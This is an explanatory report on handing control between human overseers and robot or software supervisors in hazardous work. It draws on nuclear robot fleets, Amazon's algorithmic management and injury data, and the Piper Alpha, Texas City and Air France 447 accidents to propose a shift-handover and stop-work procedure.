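### Robot fleets for nuclear sites

Real robots on nuclear work have much less authority over one another. In *Lessons learned*, Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues (2023) describe the Symbiotic Multi-Robot Fleet, which they demonstrated at RAICo1, a mock-up in Cumbria without radioactive material. A human operator coordinated the robots through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the building that showed what the robots found.

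The mission had four steps:

1. Two wheeled robots mapped the area, to reveal anything that had moved since the building plans.
2. A small drone filmed a leaking drum, and the display marked the spot as a hazard.
3. A third wheeled robot, CARMA, examined the puddle with radar and radiation sensors.
4. Spot, the four-legged robot, collected a gamma detector from a fixed robotic arm and measured at heights up to about 1.2 metres, which CARMA could not reach.

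This mix of sensors is better for catching errors than a team of identical language models, because the drone's camera and CARMA's radar are unlikely to fail in the same way. The camera could show a puddle, and the radar could distinguish plain water from the salt solution that stood in for radioactive liquid. But the demonstration did not test whether the robots would catch a false reading, and the gamma readings were simulated for safety. The operator decided when to send Spot and drove it to the spill by remote control.

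Physical robots can spread problems to each other in ways that software can't. Mitchell and colleagues report that in an underground robot contest, a tracked robot freed a stuck one by bumping into it and then lost its own position on the map. Each team had one human operator, and some operators received up to 13 detections a minute while also having to steer stuck robots.

Communication faults sometimes limited the start of missions at RAICo1, and the digital twin received data only after the mission. Mitchell and colleagues found no procedure or regulation for deploying such a fleet. Mitchell told World Nuclear News, in *SMuRFs to help in nuclear decommissioning*, that people would still have to oversee and direct the fleet.

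The University of Glasgow's *SMuRFs could help make nuclear decommissioning work safer* describes adding more kinds of robot as the next step. Three members of the team, Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, later worked on the simulation in which software assigned nuclear tasks to between four and ten robots. The swabbing tool that Sellafield Ltd tried on the real site in 2026 came from the same RAICo collaboration, but it was fitted to only one robot, which a person controlled.

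### Reaching a robot in time

Fleets of humanoid robots would make human intervention harder still. The research survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) concludes that how to ensure timely intervention across a fleet of connected humanoids "remains unclear". One existing method, Fleet-DAgger, sends human help first to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face high risk. It assumes a person can switch between robots instantly, and it ignores network delays.

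A wheeled robot can usually brake when it loses its connection, but a walking humanoid has to keep balancing. Stopping is therefore not automatically a safe state, meaning the condition work should default to when nobody is competently in charge. In a simulation that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a humanoid controlled entirely over the network could walk only if the constant delay was at most 3 milliseconds. Keeping the fastest corrections on board raised the limit to 25 milliseconds. The drivers in the takeover studies needed about a hundred times as long on average, so a human overseer could not take over quickly enough to keep a robot from falling.

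Two humanoids carrying one object can also make each other fall. In another simulation, the rear robot needed to step within about 0.72 seconds of its partner's movement but took about 1.3 seconds, and the leading robot fell.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore want each robot to keep control of its own balance, force limits and protective falls when the network fails. These protections cover the robot's body, but they would not correct an outdated contamination map that the whole fleet was using, or a faulty skill that one robot had learned and the network had copied to the rest.

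A person may still have time to step in when such errors occur, provided the new orders reach the robots. Nguyen and colleagues say that a change of authority must reach every affected robot and remain traceable to the person who approved it. If a shielding wall blocks the signal to one of six robots, the other five will follow the human overseer while the sixth continues with the robot supervisor's last order, possibly in the same room as the crew.

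## Workplaces where software directs or watches people

Many employers already use software to assign, monitor or rate work, or to discipline workers, a practice called algorithmic management. Their workers spend months under the system and can lose their jobs, conditions no laboratory can reproduce. But employers tend to change the software, the machinery and the pace of work together, so it is hard to tell which change harmed or helped workers. Warehouses are the best-documented cases, though their hazards differ from those of a contaminated site. The audit agency of the US Congress reports that the most common warehouse injuries come from overexertion (GAO, 2024).

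### Safety monitoring in hazardous jobs

Farms, building sites and mines have begun to use protective equipment with built-in sensors. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, describes helmets that track vital signs and fatigue and detect harmful gases. Other systems check for missing protective gear or malfunctioning machines. In most workplaces this software advises human staff, who can overrule it by ignoring its alerts. Evidence of its effect on workers' health and safety is still very limited, according to Nikolova.

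If a gas warning goes straight to the worker, the worker can leave at once. Sending it to a supervisor first lets the supervisor dismiss false alarms but delays real ones. Fatigue readings raise another problem, because an employer could use the same data to send a tired worker for a rest or to identify a slow one.

### How Amazon's software directs warehouse work

Warehouse software performs more of the four supervisory functions. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, note that warehouses regularly use algorithms to calculate each employee's productivity and pace in real time. At Amazon's robotic warehouses, the system also schedules and instructs workers, since robots carry tall containers of goods to a worker's station, often one straight after another, and a screen assigns the next task.

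Software also helps to enforce the pace of work. The fullest account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which is responsible for labour. The staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon, which disputes their conclusions. Amazon compares each worker's weekly speed with that of colleagues doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5 per cent may receive a warning. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this happens very rarely. In 2020 the automatic warnings went only to people working at half the expected rate or less, but the staff could not establish whether that condition still applied.

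Managers can overrule the software, within limits. In one case the system recorded 48 minutes of unexplained idle time, and the employee said they had made several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34. In at least some warehouses, another program sets how many audits of workers junior managers carry out each day and which questions they ask. Their superiors judge them partly on the results, which gives them a reason not to make exceptions even though they have the authority to.

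A robot supervisor that counted idle time in this way would weaken stop-work authority. Someone who paused to inspect a torn glove would be counted as idle until a person accepted their explanation, and workers at Amazon can wait days or weeks to give one. A site could avoid this by automatically excluding safety pauses from the count.

### Injuries in robotic and traditional warehouses

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared robotic and traditional Amazon warehouses, using yearly injury records for 141 sites from 2016 to 2020. Robotics was associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries (those that caused at least one missed day of work) and 77 per cent more non-severe ones.

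Whether total injuries rise depends on the starting mix of severe and non-severe injuries. If a traditional warehouse had 100 of each in a year, a robotic one of the same size would have 60 severe and 177 non-severe, or 237 instead of 200. The total would fall only if the traditional warehouse had almost twice as many severe injuries as non-severe ones. Some of the shift could also come from classification, because an injury no longer counts as severe if the employer finds the person light work instead of sending them home.

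Robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, which probably explains much of the fall in severe injuries. The work left for people is faster and more repetitive. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that some workers in robotic centres had to pick items two to three times as fast as those elsewhere. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to pace. The rise was sharpest around the winter holidays and Amazon's Prime Day sale, when the robots were the same but demand was higher, which supports their explanation.

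Amazon sets speed requirements in its traditional warehouses too, so the 77 per cent comes from comparing two groups that software tracks, one of which also works with robots. It is therefore not the effect of taking orders from software.

Comparisons of injury rates between Amazon and other companies depend heavily on which companies are included. Amazon recorded about 6.5 injuries per 100 workers in its warehouses in 2023.

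| Comparison group, 2023 | Injuries per 100 workers | Amazon's rate relative to the group |
|---|---|---|
| All American warehouses, including Amazon's | 4.8 | 35% higher |
| Warehouses with 1,000 or more employees, including Amazon's | 5.4 | 20% higher |
| Warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, excluding Amazon's | 3.8 | 71% higher |

The first two rates are official averages cited by the Senate HELP Committee. The third comes from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, as reported by The Nation (2024). Amazon prefers the second group, arguing that its warehouses average 1,400 employees. But Amazon employs almost 80 per cent of the people in that group, so the comparison is largely of the company with itself. The third group is the fairest comparison on size, though a representative told The Nation that competitors report their injuries under different codes. None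 of the three comparisons isolates the effect of software, because other warehouses may also track their workers.

Amazon also argues that the whole accusation must be wrong, because its deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while its recorded injury rate fell by 28 per cent. But it attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast people in its warehouses were working, and the trend cannot show whether the accusation is true.

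### Separating discipline from speed

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring work rates, suspended automatic warnings for slowness and offered unlimited unpaid leave. This was the closest thing to a test of software-enforced discipline, though it was not planned as one. Injury rates fell to 40 per cent below their 2019 level. An internal team, Project Soteria, then analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees to find out why.

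The team concluded that suspending the warnings had contributed. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. Every 15 additional hours off also reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 per cent. Idle time rose once monitoring stopped, so discipline may cause injuries mainly by making people hurry. If so, the effects of pace and enforcement can't be fully separated.

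There are other explanations. The pandemic changed much else in those weeks, and someone already in pain may slow down, receive a warning and then report the injury. A second team of Amazon economists and scientists disputed Soteria's work. They found that people who handled 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who handled 100, and suggested that slower workers were more prone to injury, a trait they called "frailty". But they had no data on people's targets and could not follow anyone from day to day, so workers who slowed down because they were hurt would have produced the same pattern.

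The two teams' findings are compatible. Fast workers may get hurt less because they are skilled, while any given worker still gets hurt more when pushed to go faster. Amazon calls Soteria "debunked" and points out that a Washington State judge, after six weeks of testimony, found that the state's regulator had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the ruling survived an appeal, but it does not establish that the pace is harmless.

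Variety seems to matter separately from speed. In a three-month trial at one warehouse in 2021, muscle and joint injuries halved among people who picked items from containers when they spent at least a quarter of the shift on another job. Their picking rate fell at first from 300 to 260 items an hour, but was above 300 by the end. Scheduling software could easily arrange such rotation. Software can also direct people to work more safely. Amazon says that algorithms directing workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 per cent.

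### A limit for software to enforce

Another internal Amazon study, Project Elderwand, proposed something much like a dose budget. To protect workers' backs, it set a ceiling of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, when the average was 2,398. Software would have counted each person's picks and stopped assigning tasks to anyone working too fast until they had taken a break.

The study estimated that the ceiling would cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1 per cent. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to picks. Elderwand also found that each extra 100 picks raised the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, which would mean the ceiling cut the risk by only 3 or 4 per cent.

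Amazon says a pilot showed that the forced breaks were ineffective. A company witness in the Washington case said more specifically that the software could not enforce the limit because of the way it sampled people's work. The pilot therefore showed that this program failed to hold people to 1,940 picks, but not whether that limit would have protected their backs. Similarly, a site that wanted a robot to enforce dose budgets would have to test whether the robot counted doses correctly before it could judge whether the budgets worked.

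### When workers take direction from software

Injury records don't show how people respond to being directed. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each. All had used an AI system there for at least three months and demonstrated it during the interview. The researchers coded the transcripts, then compared who made each decision with who had to answer for it, and identified three roles.

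As an assistant, the system advised doctors, who made the final decision and wanted to know when the advice might be unreliable. As an arbiter, it approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to justify refusals to customers without knowing the reasons. As a manager, it scheduled work or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. Staff could still depart from the recommendations, but a recruiting director said that doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending".

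Once software directed workers, an explanation of a single decision was no longer enough, because their complaints were about patterns. One crew member at a multinational chain wondered why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar, and whether speed was really the reason. A decontamination worker could check one assignment against their own dose budget, but would need weeks of records for the whole crew to find out whether the robot kept sending the same people to the most radioactive rooms.

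The crew member also missed talking to managers and colleagues. In those conversations, workers had been able to ask questions and negotiate exceptions. A site that automated scheduling would need to deliberately replace them.

When someone visited to check that the crew was following the system, the crew did so for a while, then went back to its own way of working. Lee and colleagues similarly describe Cheon and Erickson's warehouse workers as subverting the metrics while appearing to comply. In a contaminated building, the equivalent might be leaving a dosemeter behind shielding to gain time. A site that measured compliance only during inspections would overestimate it. A supply chain analyst gave the opposing view that each person who ignores the system disrupts everyone else's work.

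The study is too small to show how common any of this is. Five participants had a system in the manager role, and only two of them were crew members. Almost all the participants for each role also came from one line of work, so some of the differences between roles may be differences between hospitals, banks and shops. Still, the bank staff had more responsibility than authority, which is the problem that theorists of automated driving warned of. Lee and colleagues cite other research from 2026 that found the same problem among front-line supervisors, who had to answer for the results of algorithmic management but could neither fully understand nor contest them. A human overseer who could see a robot supervisor's orders but not the reasons for them would be in the same position.

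### What the public thinks of AI safety supervision

Nikolova tested opinions of AI supervision on a much larger scale, with a representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults in late 2025. Participants read about a factory worker on an assembly line and rated the job. They then read that the factory was introducing a new safety system, run by AI, trained human supervisors or both, and rated the job again. All three versions of the system monitored for hazards and fatigue and recommended actions, such as taking a break, which the worker could decline.

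The table shows how the two AI systems compared with human supervisors, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

| Rating | AI alone | AI with human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness of the work | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Social value of the job | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
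| Effectiveness in improving safety | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

Respondents thought AI was about as effective as people but expected it to make the job slightly worse. Expected satisfaction fell by 0.15, or roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. The effects on dignity and privacy were about three to four times as large as those on the first three ratings. Respondents did not think the worker deserved higher pay to make up for these effects.

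Nikolova had expected that keeping human supervisors would soften the effect, but it did not. In the descriptions, both AI systems used cameras and helmets with sensors, while the human supervisors in the third version walked around and looked. Adding supervisors to the AI may not have helped because the cameras stayed and people now watched the worker as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people disliked the AI or the constant filming. A fourth group, with human supervisors watching through the same cameras, would have separated these two explanations.

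The respondents were also guessing how someone else would feel. Their average age was about 55, and only about half had a job. People who have worked beside a gas detector for years might worry less about privacy, or they might worry more if they have learned that the employer uses the data for other purposes.

### Why laboratory participants were happier

These complaints seem to contradict the experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, in which people building Lego kits were most willing to work with a robot again when it allocated all the tasks. The robot's different function explains part of the conflict. It scheduled work but did not film anyone or issue warnings, whereas the Dutch respondents were judging surveillance. In online posts that George Mason University describes, warehouse staff at robotic centres also praised the work, calling it "not physically exhausting" and better than at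 traditional centres.

The crew members' dislike of scheduling software is harder to reconcile with the Lego results, since the Lego participants were glad to give up scheduling. But the crew members' alternative was a manager they could talk to, while the Lego participants' was a planning exercise. A pattern of unfair assignments also takes weeks to notice, and the Lego sessions were far too short for one to emerge. The workplace comparison is more relevant to a decontamination crew, which would be giving up a foreman, though the evidence for it is much thinner.

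An employer could test this by having a foreman and the software schedule the same crew in alternate months, with the same targets, cameras and penalties. Differences in injuries, refusals and complaints would then be much easier to attribute to the change of scheduler.

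## Accident reports and a handover procedure drawn from them

Crews on hazardous sites already change supervisors at the end of every shift. In 1983, a communication failure between shifts at Sellafield led to an accidental discharge of highly radioactive waste liquor into the sea, according to *Shift handover*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Official inquiries have reconstructed a few other failures in much more detail, including two handovers between people, on an oil platform and at a refinery, and one from an autopilot to an aircraft's pilots. These cases show which information goes missing and how people come to disagree about who is in charge, though none involved a robot supervisor.

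### Piper Alpha: a pump with a missing valve

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, north-east of Aberdeen. Explosions and fires destroyed it on the night of 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Most of the physical evidence sank, so the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen had to work out the most likely cause from the testimony of survivors and other witnesses.

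The platform had two pumps for condensate, a liquid that was mostly propane. Pump A was out of service for maintenance that had not yet begun. Under a separate permit, workers had also removed the pump's pressure relief valve and fitted a metal plate over the opening, without testing it for leaks. They had not put the valve back by the end of their shift. When pump B stopped at about 9.45 p.m. and would not restart, the night shift tried to bring pump A back into use. Condensate leaked past the plate and exploded.

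Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, consider the decision to restart pump A reasonable given what the operators knew. They knew about the planned maintenance but not about the missing valve. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the inquiry's report, staff discussed the pump work at the change of shift without mentioning the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log recorded its removal. The two permits did not refer to each other. The safety office filed suspended permits by trade and not by location, so an operator who checked might have found one permit and still missed the other. The valve had been removed from a position one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away, where nobody at the pump would notice it was missing.

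The maintenance crew and the operators both had reason to think the pump was in their hands, the crew because their job ran until the morning and the operators because they believed they could restart it. Occidental, which ran the platform, required the two groups to inspect the work site and sign off the permit together. But the operators were busy with their own handover at that hour, so maintenance staff got into the habit of signing the permit and leaving it behind.

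Confusion about authority also made the fire worse. The explosion cut Piper Alpha's communications, and managers on neighbouring platforms assumed that someone would tell them if they needed to shut down. According to Macleod and Richardson, one platform began shutting down oil production about 40 minutes after the explosion and another after an hour. In the meantime, their oil flowed back to Piper Alpha and fed the fire. The survivors on Piper Alpha found their own way to the sea, but many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block, as their training required, and 81 people died there waiting for instructions.

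In both places, people took silence to mean they should carry on as before. If a robot supervisor failed without warning, its crew and any robots under it would be in the same position. They would need to know beforehand what to do if orders stopped, and they would need an alternative to any place of refuge in case it became unsafe.

The fire pumps did not start automatically because staff had switched them to manual to protect divers from the suction, and after the explosion nobody could reach the controls. The precaution made sense while divers were near the inlets, but diving was so frequent that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. If a site let an overseer disable a robot's automatic stop for a particular task, the stop would need to turn back on automatically afterwards.

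The inquiry made 106 recommendations. The main one, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, was that each operator should present the regulator with a "safety case" covering its major hazards, safety management and means of escape. The operator would also have to audit whether staff followed its procedures. Cullen recommended that companies make their permit systems more alike without imposing a single standard, according to Hansard's *Offshore installations*.

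Auditing mattered because Occidental had already had a warning. Ten months before the disaster, a rigger died in an accident on the platform after the night shift improvised a lifting job without an additional permit and with too little information from the day shift. In a 2018 speech, Cullen recalled that the company's investigation of that death did not examine the quality of the handover between the maintenance leaders. The platform still had no set handover procedure in July 1988.

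### Texas City: two shifts and one line in a logbook

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), traces the explosion to the restart of a distillation tower after maintenance. Operators pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. The liquid overflowed through relief valves and out of a vent stack, and its vapour caught fire.

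The startup spanned two shifts. During the night, an operator in a small control room near the tower filled the tower's lower part and the connected equipment. The operator did not mark off the completed steps in the written procedure, and left about an hour early after speaking briefly with the supervisor and the colleague in the main control room. The main logbook contained only the entry "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with". "Raff" is short for raffinate, the liquid that the tower separates.

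The day operator who took over the main control board at six o'clock understood this to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. The colleague going off duty could add little because they had not taken part in the filling. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

Authority over the startup was also unclear. At a morning meeting, a second supervisor on the day shift, who had no experience of the unit, heard that the startup could not go ahead because the storage tanks were thought to be full. Nobody told the crew. The experienced supervisor told them to start but later left because of a family emergency, and it was then unclear who was supervising the unit. After the accident, no manager above the frontline supervisors acknowledged authorising the startup.

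The absent supervisor telephoned shortly after one o'clock, heard that pressure in the tower was high, and suggested opening a valve to relieve it. Nobody on the call discussed whether the tower was too full. The overseer of a robot supervisor could easily make the same mistake when joining a job by radio, and deal with the symptom the crew describes before finding out what state the job is in.

A misunderstood instruction did more direct damage. The operator at the control board took it to mean that heavy raffinate must not go to storage, and closed the valve that would have drained the tower. The lead operator believed the instruction had been about light raffinate. They had spoken hurriedly by telephone and radio, and neither wrote the instruction down. If the board operator had repeated it in full, the lead operator could have corrected the misunderstanding.

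About 15 minutes before the explosion, the level indicator showed roughly 8 feet of liquid when the tower actually held 158 feet. A second alarm, wired separately, should have sounded during the night but never did. The operators did not know the level at which it was set to sound, so its silence seemed to confirm the false reading.

It is hard to know whether a better shift handover would have prevented the explosion, because the day operator could see that the indicator stood at 97 per cent when pumping resumed, and operators often kept the level high on purpose during startups. The CSB also blames cost-cutting, poor training, faulty equipment and fatigue among operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. The case that a better handover would have prevented the accident is much stronger for Piper Alpha, because an operator who knew that the relief valve was missing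 is very unlikely to have started the pump.

The agency first recommended an independent panel on BP's safety management, a safe distance between occupied trailers and process units, and safer alternatives to open vent stacks. For communication, its report recommends clearly defined roles and a protocol among key positions, particularly at shift change, with messages both spoken and written and a chance for feedback. BP already had much of this advice. One of its training documents recommended overlapping supervisors during startups, and its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had adopted a policy on shift communication. Texas City did not require its operators to follow either.

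### Air France 447: control without understanding

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit, leaving two copilots at the controls, according to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, the pilots' control inputs destabilised the flight path, and the crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

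One copilot announced having the controls about a second after the disconnection, which is excellent by the usual measure of takeover time. But the copilot did not know what was wrong with the aircraft. The display listed the functions that had dropped out but had no message for disagreeing airspeeds.

The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speed readings, and the pilots had no better ones. Similarly, if a robot supervisor handed over because its radiation sensors had failed, the overseer would have to direct the crew without knowing the dose rate. The overseer would need a second source of readings, such as the workers' own dosemeters, for the takeover to do much good.

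The two copilots also lost track of which of them was flying. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the second announced a change of control and took priority. The first took it back almost at once without saying so. The aircraft's sidesticks are not linked, so neither pilot could feel the other's movements. The captain had left without explicitly settling who was in charge or how the copilots should divide the tasks. When he returned, neither could explain what was happening.

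The investigators recommended regular practice in flying by hand at high altitude, including recovery from a stall. Bainbridge used the same reasoning when she advised that operators of automated plants should sometimes run them by hand. The investigators also recommended additional criteria for pilots who stand in for a captain, so that crews would divide their tasks better.

### Poor handovers that do no harm

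An inquiry starts from a disaster and works backwards, so it cannot show how often an equally poor handover does no harm. Suppose a company has 1,000 handovers a year, 600 of them poor, and ten accidents follow. If six of the accidents come after a poor handover, poor handovers are no more dangerous than good ones, even though most of the accident reports would mention one. If nine do, the risk is 1.5 per cent after a poor handover, six times the 0.25 per cent after a good one. Accident reports can show how many accidents followed a poor handover, but not how many handovers were poor in total.

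The CSB examined 17 startups of the Texas City tower from the five years before the disaster. Most had abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, but none ended in a comparable disaster. We do not know how well the shifts communicated on those occasions. To estimate the danger of a poor handover, somebody would have to grade ordinary handovers, including the many that are not followed by an accident.

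Hospitals have come closer to doing this than heavy industry has. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues studied handovers between junior doctors in the children's departments of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The programme, called I-PASS, gives each handover five parts:

- **I**llness severity, or how sick the patient is
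- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list, with what remains to be done
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans, covering what might go wrong and what to do then
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver, who restates the main points and asks questions

The researchers counted errors for six months before the hospitals introduced the programme and for six months afterwards, over 10,740 admissions in all.

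| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Preventable harm fell by about one case per 70 admissions. Spoken handovers took 2.4 minutes per patient before and 2.5 afterwards, so the improvement did not come from talking for longer.

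The study's main weakness is that it compared one period with an earlier one and had no control hospitals, so other improvements in the meantime could account for part of the change. The hospitals started at different times, so a single outside event is an unlikely explanation. The rate of unpreventable harm stayed steady, which suggests that the reviewers did not just become less thorough, since that should have lowered this rate too. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also combined the five-part format with training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study cannot show which of these mattered.

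At 2.5 minutes a person, a handover covering a decontamination crew of six would take 15 minutes, which may be longer than a worker can safely stay in a highly radioactive room. The full briefing suits a planned change of supervisor between entries, but an urgent handover needs a much shorter version.

### Briefings for commanders and words for pilots

Emergency services and pilots have practices for transferring authority while the danger continues. These practices came mainly from operating experience, and the evidence for them is weaker than for I-PASS.

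Many American emergency services work under the Incident Command System, a common set of rules for running the response to a fire or other disaster. The outgoing commander should brief the new one, face to face where possible, on what has happened, the current objectives and priorities, who is working where, which resources have arrived or are on the way, how people are communicating, and what might go wrong. The commanders then tell everyone at the incident when the transfer takes effect. Somebody more senior or better qualified does not take command just by arriving. That rule would suit an overseer who joins the crew's radio channel to listen, since the workers could otherwise take any remark as an order.

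Pilots use three short statements to exchange the controls of an aircraft. The pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls." The other replies, "I have the flight controls," and the first confirms by repeating, "You have the flight controls." The first pilot keeps flying until the other has replied, and both look to check that control has changed hands. The exchange takes a few seconds and establishes who is flying, but it doesn't include the state of the aircraft. Although it is short, pilots may not use it under stress, as on Flight 447, when priority changed without an announcement.

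Someone taking over a crew from a robot first needs a briefing on the situation, like the one between commanders, and then a transfer of authority, like the exchange between pilots.

### A procedure for people and robots

The procedure below combines these practices with lessons from the three accidents. It is not an adopted standard, and nobody has tested it with a robot supervisor. The parts about briefing and reading back have the most support, while the parts about robots are extrapolations.

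1. **Preconditions.** The best time to hand over is when nobody is inside. HSE similarly advises planning maintenance so that it finishes within one shift. If people are inside, the crew pauses at a point where it can safely wait. The receiver must be free to take charge, have working communications with every worker, and have a source of dose readings.
2. **State briefing.** The outgoing supervisor states who is inside and where, how long each can stay, which hold points remain, whether the permit is valid, what is out of order, and what could go wrong next. All permits for the same place appear together, including suspended ones.
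3. **Read-back.** The receiver repeats the essential facts, and the outgoing supervisor corrects them. HPOG's *Human Factors*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, recommends such feedback so that the sender knows the message has arrived and made sense. The receiver also checks at least one fact independently, for example by asking the workers to call out their names and dosemeter readings.
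4. **Explicit acceptance.** The receiver says, "I have the crew." Logging in, touching a screen or speaking on the channel does not count.
5. **One authority at a time.** Until then, the outgoing supervisor keeps directing the crew and counting stay times. Afterwards, only the new one can send people in, assign work or extend a stay. The system blocks further orders from the old one, apart from orders to stop.
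6. **Notice to every worker.** Each worker hears who is now in charge and acknowledges it. Other crews and robots that depend on the job get the same notice.
7. **A log.** The log records the time, both supervisors, the state of the job and anything unresolved. It holds the readings themselves and not just ticks, because at Texas City a supervisor initialled equipment checks that technicians had not finished.
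8. **A safe state if acceptance fails.** If the receiver does not answer, gives a wrong read-back or cannot reach a worker in time, tools stop and the crew leaves by a route agreed beforehand. Where leaving at once would be more dangerous, as with a half-sealed container, the briefing before the job specifies what to do first.

HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* gives much the same guidance for human supervisors. It should be clear who is in charge, with no important gaps or overlaps, and a crew that cannot finish a job in one shift should leave it in a safe state with clear instructions.

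Each direction of handover has its own likely failure, and so needs a further check.

| Handover | Likely failure | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Human to robot | The person knows something that is missing from the robot's data, such as a torn glove | The person asks each worker about unrecorded problems, enters them, and stays on call while the robot directs the first few tasks |
| Robot to human | The person accepts before understanding the situation | The robot keeps authority until the person has correctly stated who is inside and how long each can stay |
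| Robot to robot | The second robot copies an error from the first | The second robot compares the records with its own measurements and the workers' dosemeters, and a human overseer approves the transfer |

A robot should also be able to refuse a handover. If a person tries to leave it in charge of a room where one of its sensors has failed, the robot should refuse and report why, and the person should stay in charge. Otherwise the person could put the robot in charge of work it cannot supervise.

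Reading back is a weak safeguard between robots. Software can confirm that a list of workers and doses was transmitted exactly, but if the first robot has recorded a worker in the wrong room, the second will confirm the same mistake. The check against other instruments therefore matters more here than in the other two cases. Somebody other than the two robots should also be responsible for the whole job, as having a named safety lead improved some of the teams of AI agents.

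Handover is hardest when the robot supervisor fails completely, because it cannot brief anyone. The overseer then needs a copy of the crew list and stay times that does not depend on the robot, such as a display at the entrance that updates whenever a worker passes or a dosemeter sends a reading. For a small crew, a person at the entrance with a board and a clock could keep the same record.

There is no time in an urgent handover for all eight steps in full. The minimum is probably who is inside, how long each of them has and which way is out, followed by a read-back and "I have the crew". The rest of the briefing can wait until people are safe. Crews would have to practise the short version separately, because someone who has only done the long one may try to finish it while a worker's time runs out.

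### Stopping work without the robot

Any worker, either supervisor and the overseer should be able to stop the job at any point, including halfway through a handover, as an exception to the rule of one authority at a time. A worker should be able to do so without the robot's agreement, for example by pressing a button that cuts power to the tools and alerts the overseer directly. The robot should not be able to cancel the stop or count the time against the worker. A person should authorise the restart after talking to whoever stopped the job.

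Every worker also needs an alarm independent of the robot supervisor. A personal dosemeter with its own sensor, battery and sounder would warn the worker even if the robot had lost contact or was relying on a false reading. Its signal should go directly to the worker and the overseer at the same time.

The alarm at Texas City was wired separately but still failed, and nobody noticed. Workers should therefore test the alarm before each entry and know the dose at which it will sound, so that they can tell when it has failed to. False alarms are also a problem, because a crew that leaves several times a day for nothing will start to ignore the signal. Workers who doubt an alarm can check it against a second meter once they are outside.

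### When the robot must call

The procedure works only if the robot asks for help early enough. The latest time for the call follows from the dose budget:

latest call = (dose budget ÷ dose rate) − exit time − takeover time − waiting time

The worker at the wall had a dose budget of 0.5 millisieverts and was receiving 2 millisieverts an hour, which allowed 15 minutes in total. If getting out takes 3 minutes at the same dose rate, the worker must start to leave by minute 12. If the overseer needs 1.5 minutes to take over, the robot must call the overseer by minute 10.5.

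That assumes an overseer who is free. If the overseer may first have to deal with another crew for 1.5 minutes, the robot must call by minute 9. The timetable then has no slack:

| Minute | Dose so far | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.30 mSv | The robot calls, but the overseer is busy with another crew |
| 10.5 | 0.35 mSv | The overseer turns to this crew |
| 12 | 0.40 mSv | The overseer has taken over, and the worker starts to leave |
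| 15 | 0.50 mSv | The worker is out |

If the robot finds a reason to hand over after minute 9, the withdrawal must begin without waiting for the overseer. The crew should not wait until minute 12 for an answer, because that would mean relying on the robot to keep time when something has gone wrong, possibly with its own count of the minutes. The overseer can take charge while the worker is walking out.

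The 1.5 minutes for the takeover would have to come from drills on the site, each timed until the overseer has read back the facts correctly and the worker has acknowledged the change. Using the average drill time would be too optimistic. If the slowest tenth of overseers needed 3 minutes or more, a site that allowed exactly 3 would have to make the call by minute 7.5, and about one takeover in ten would still finish late.

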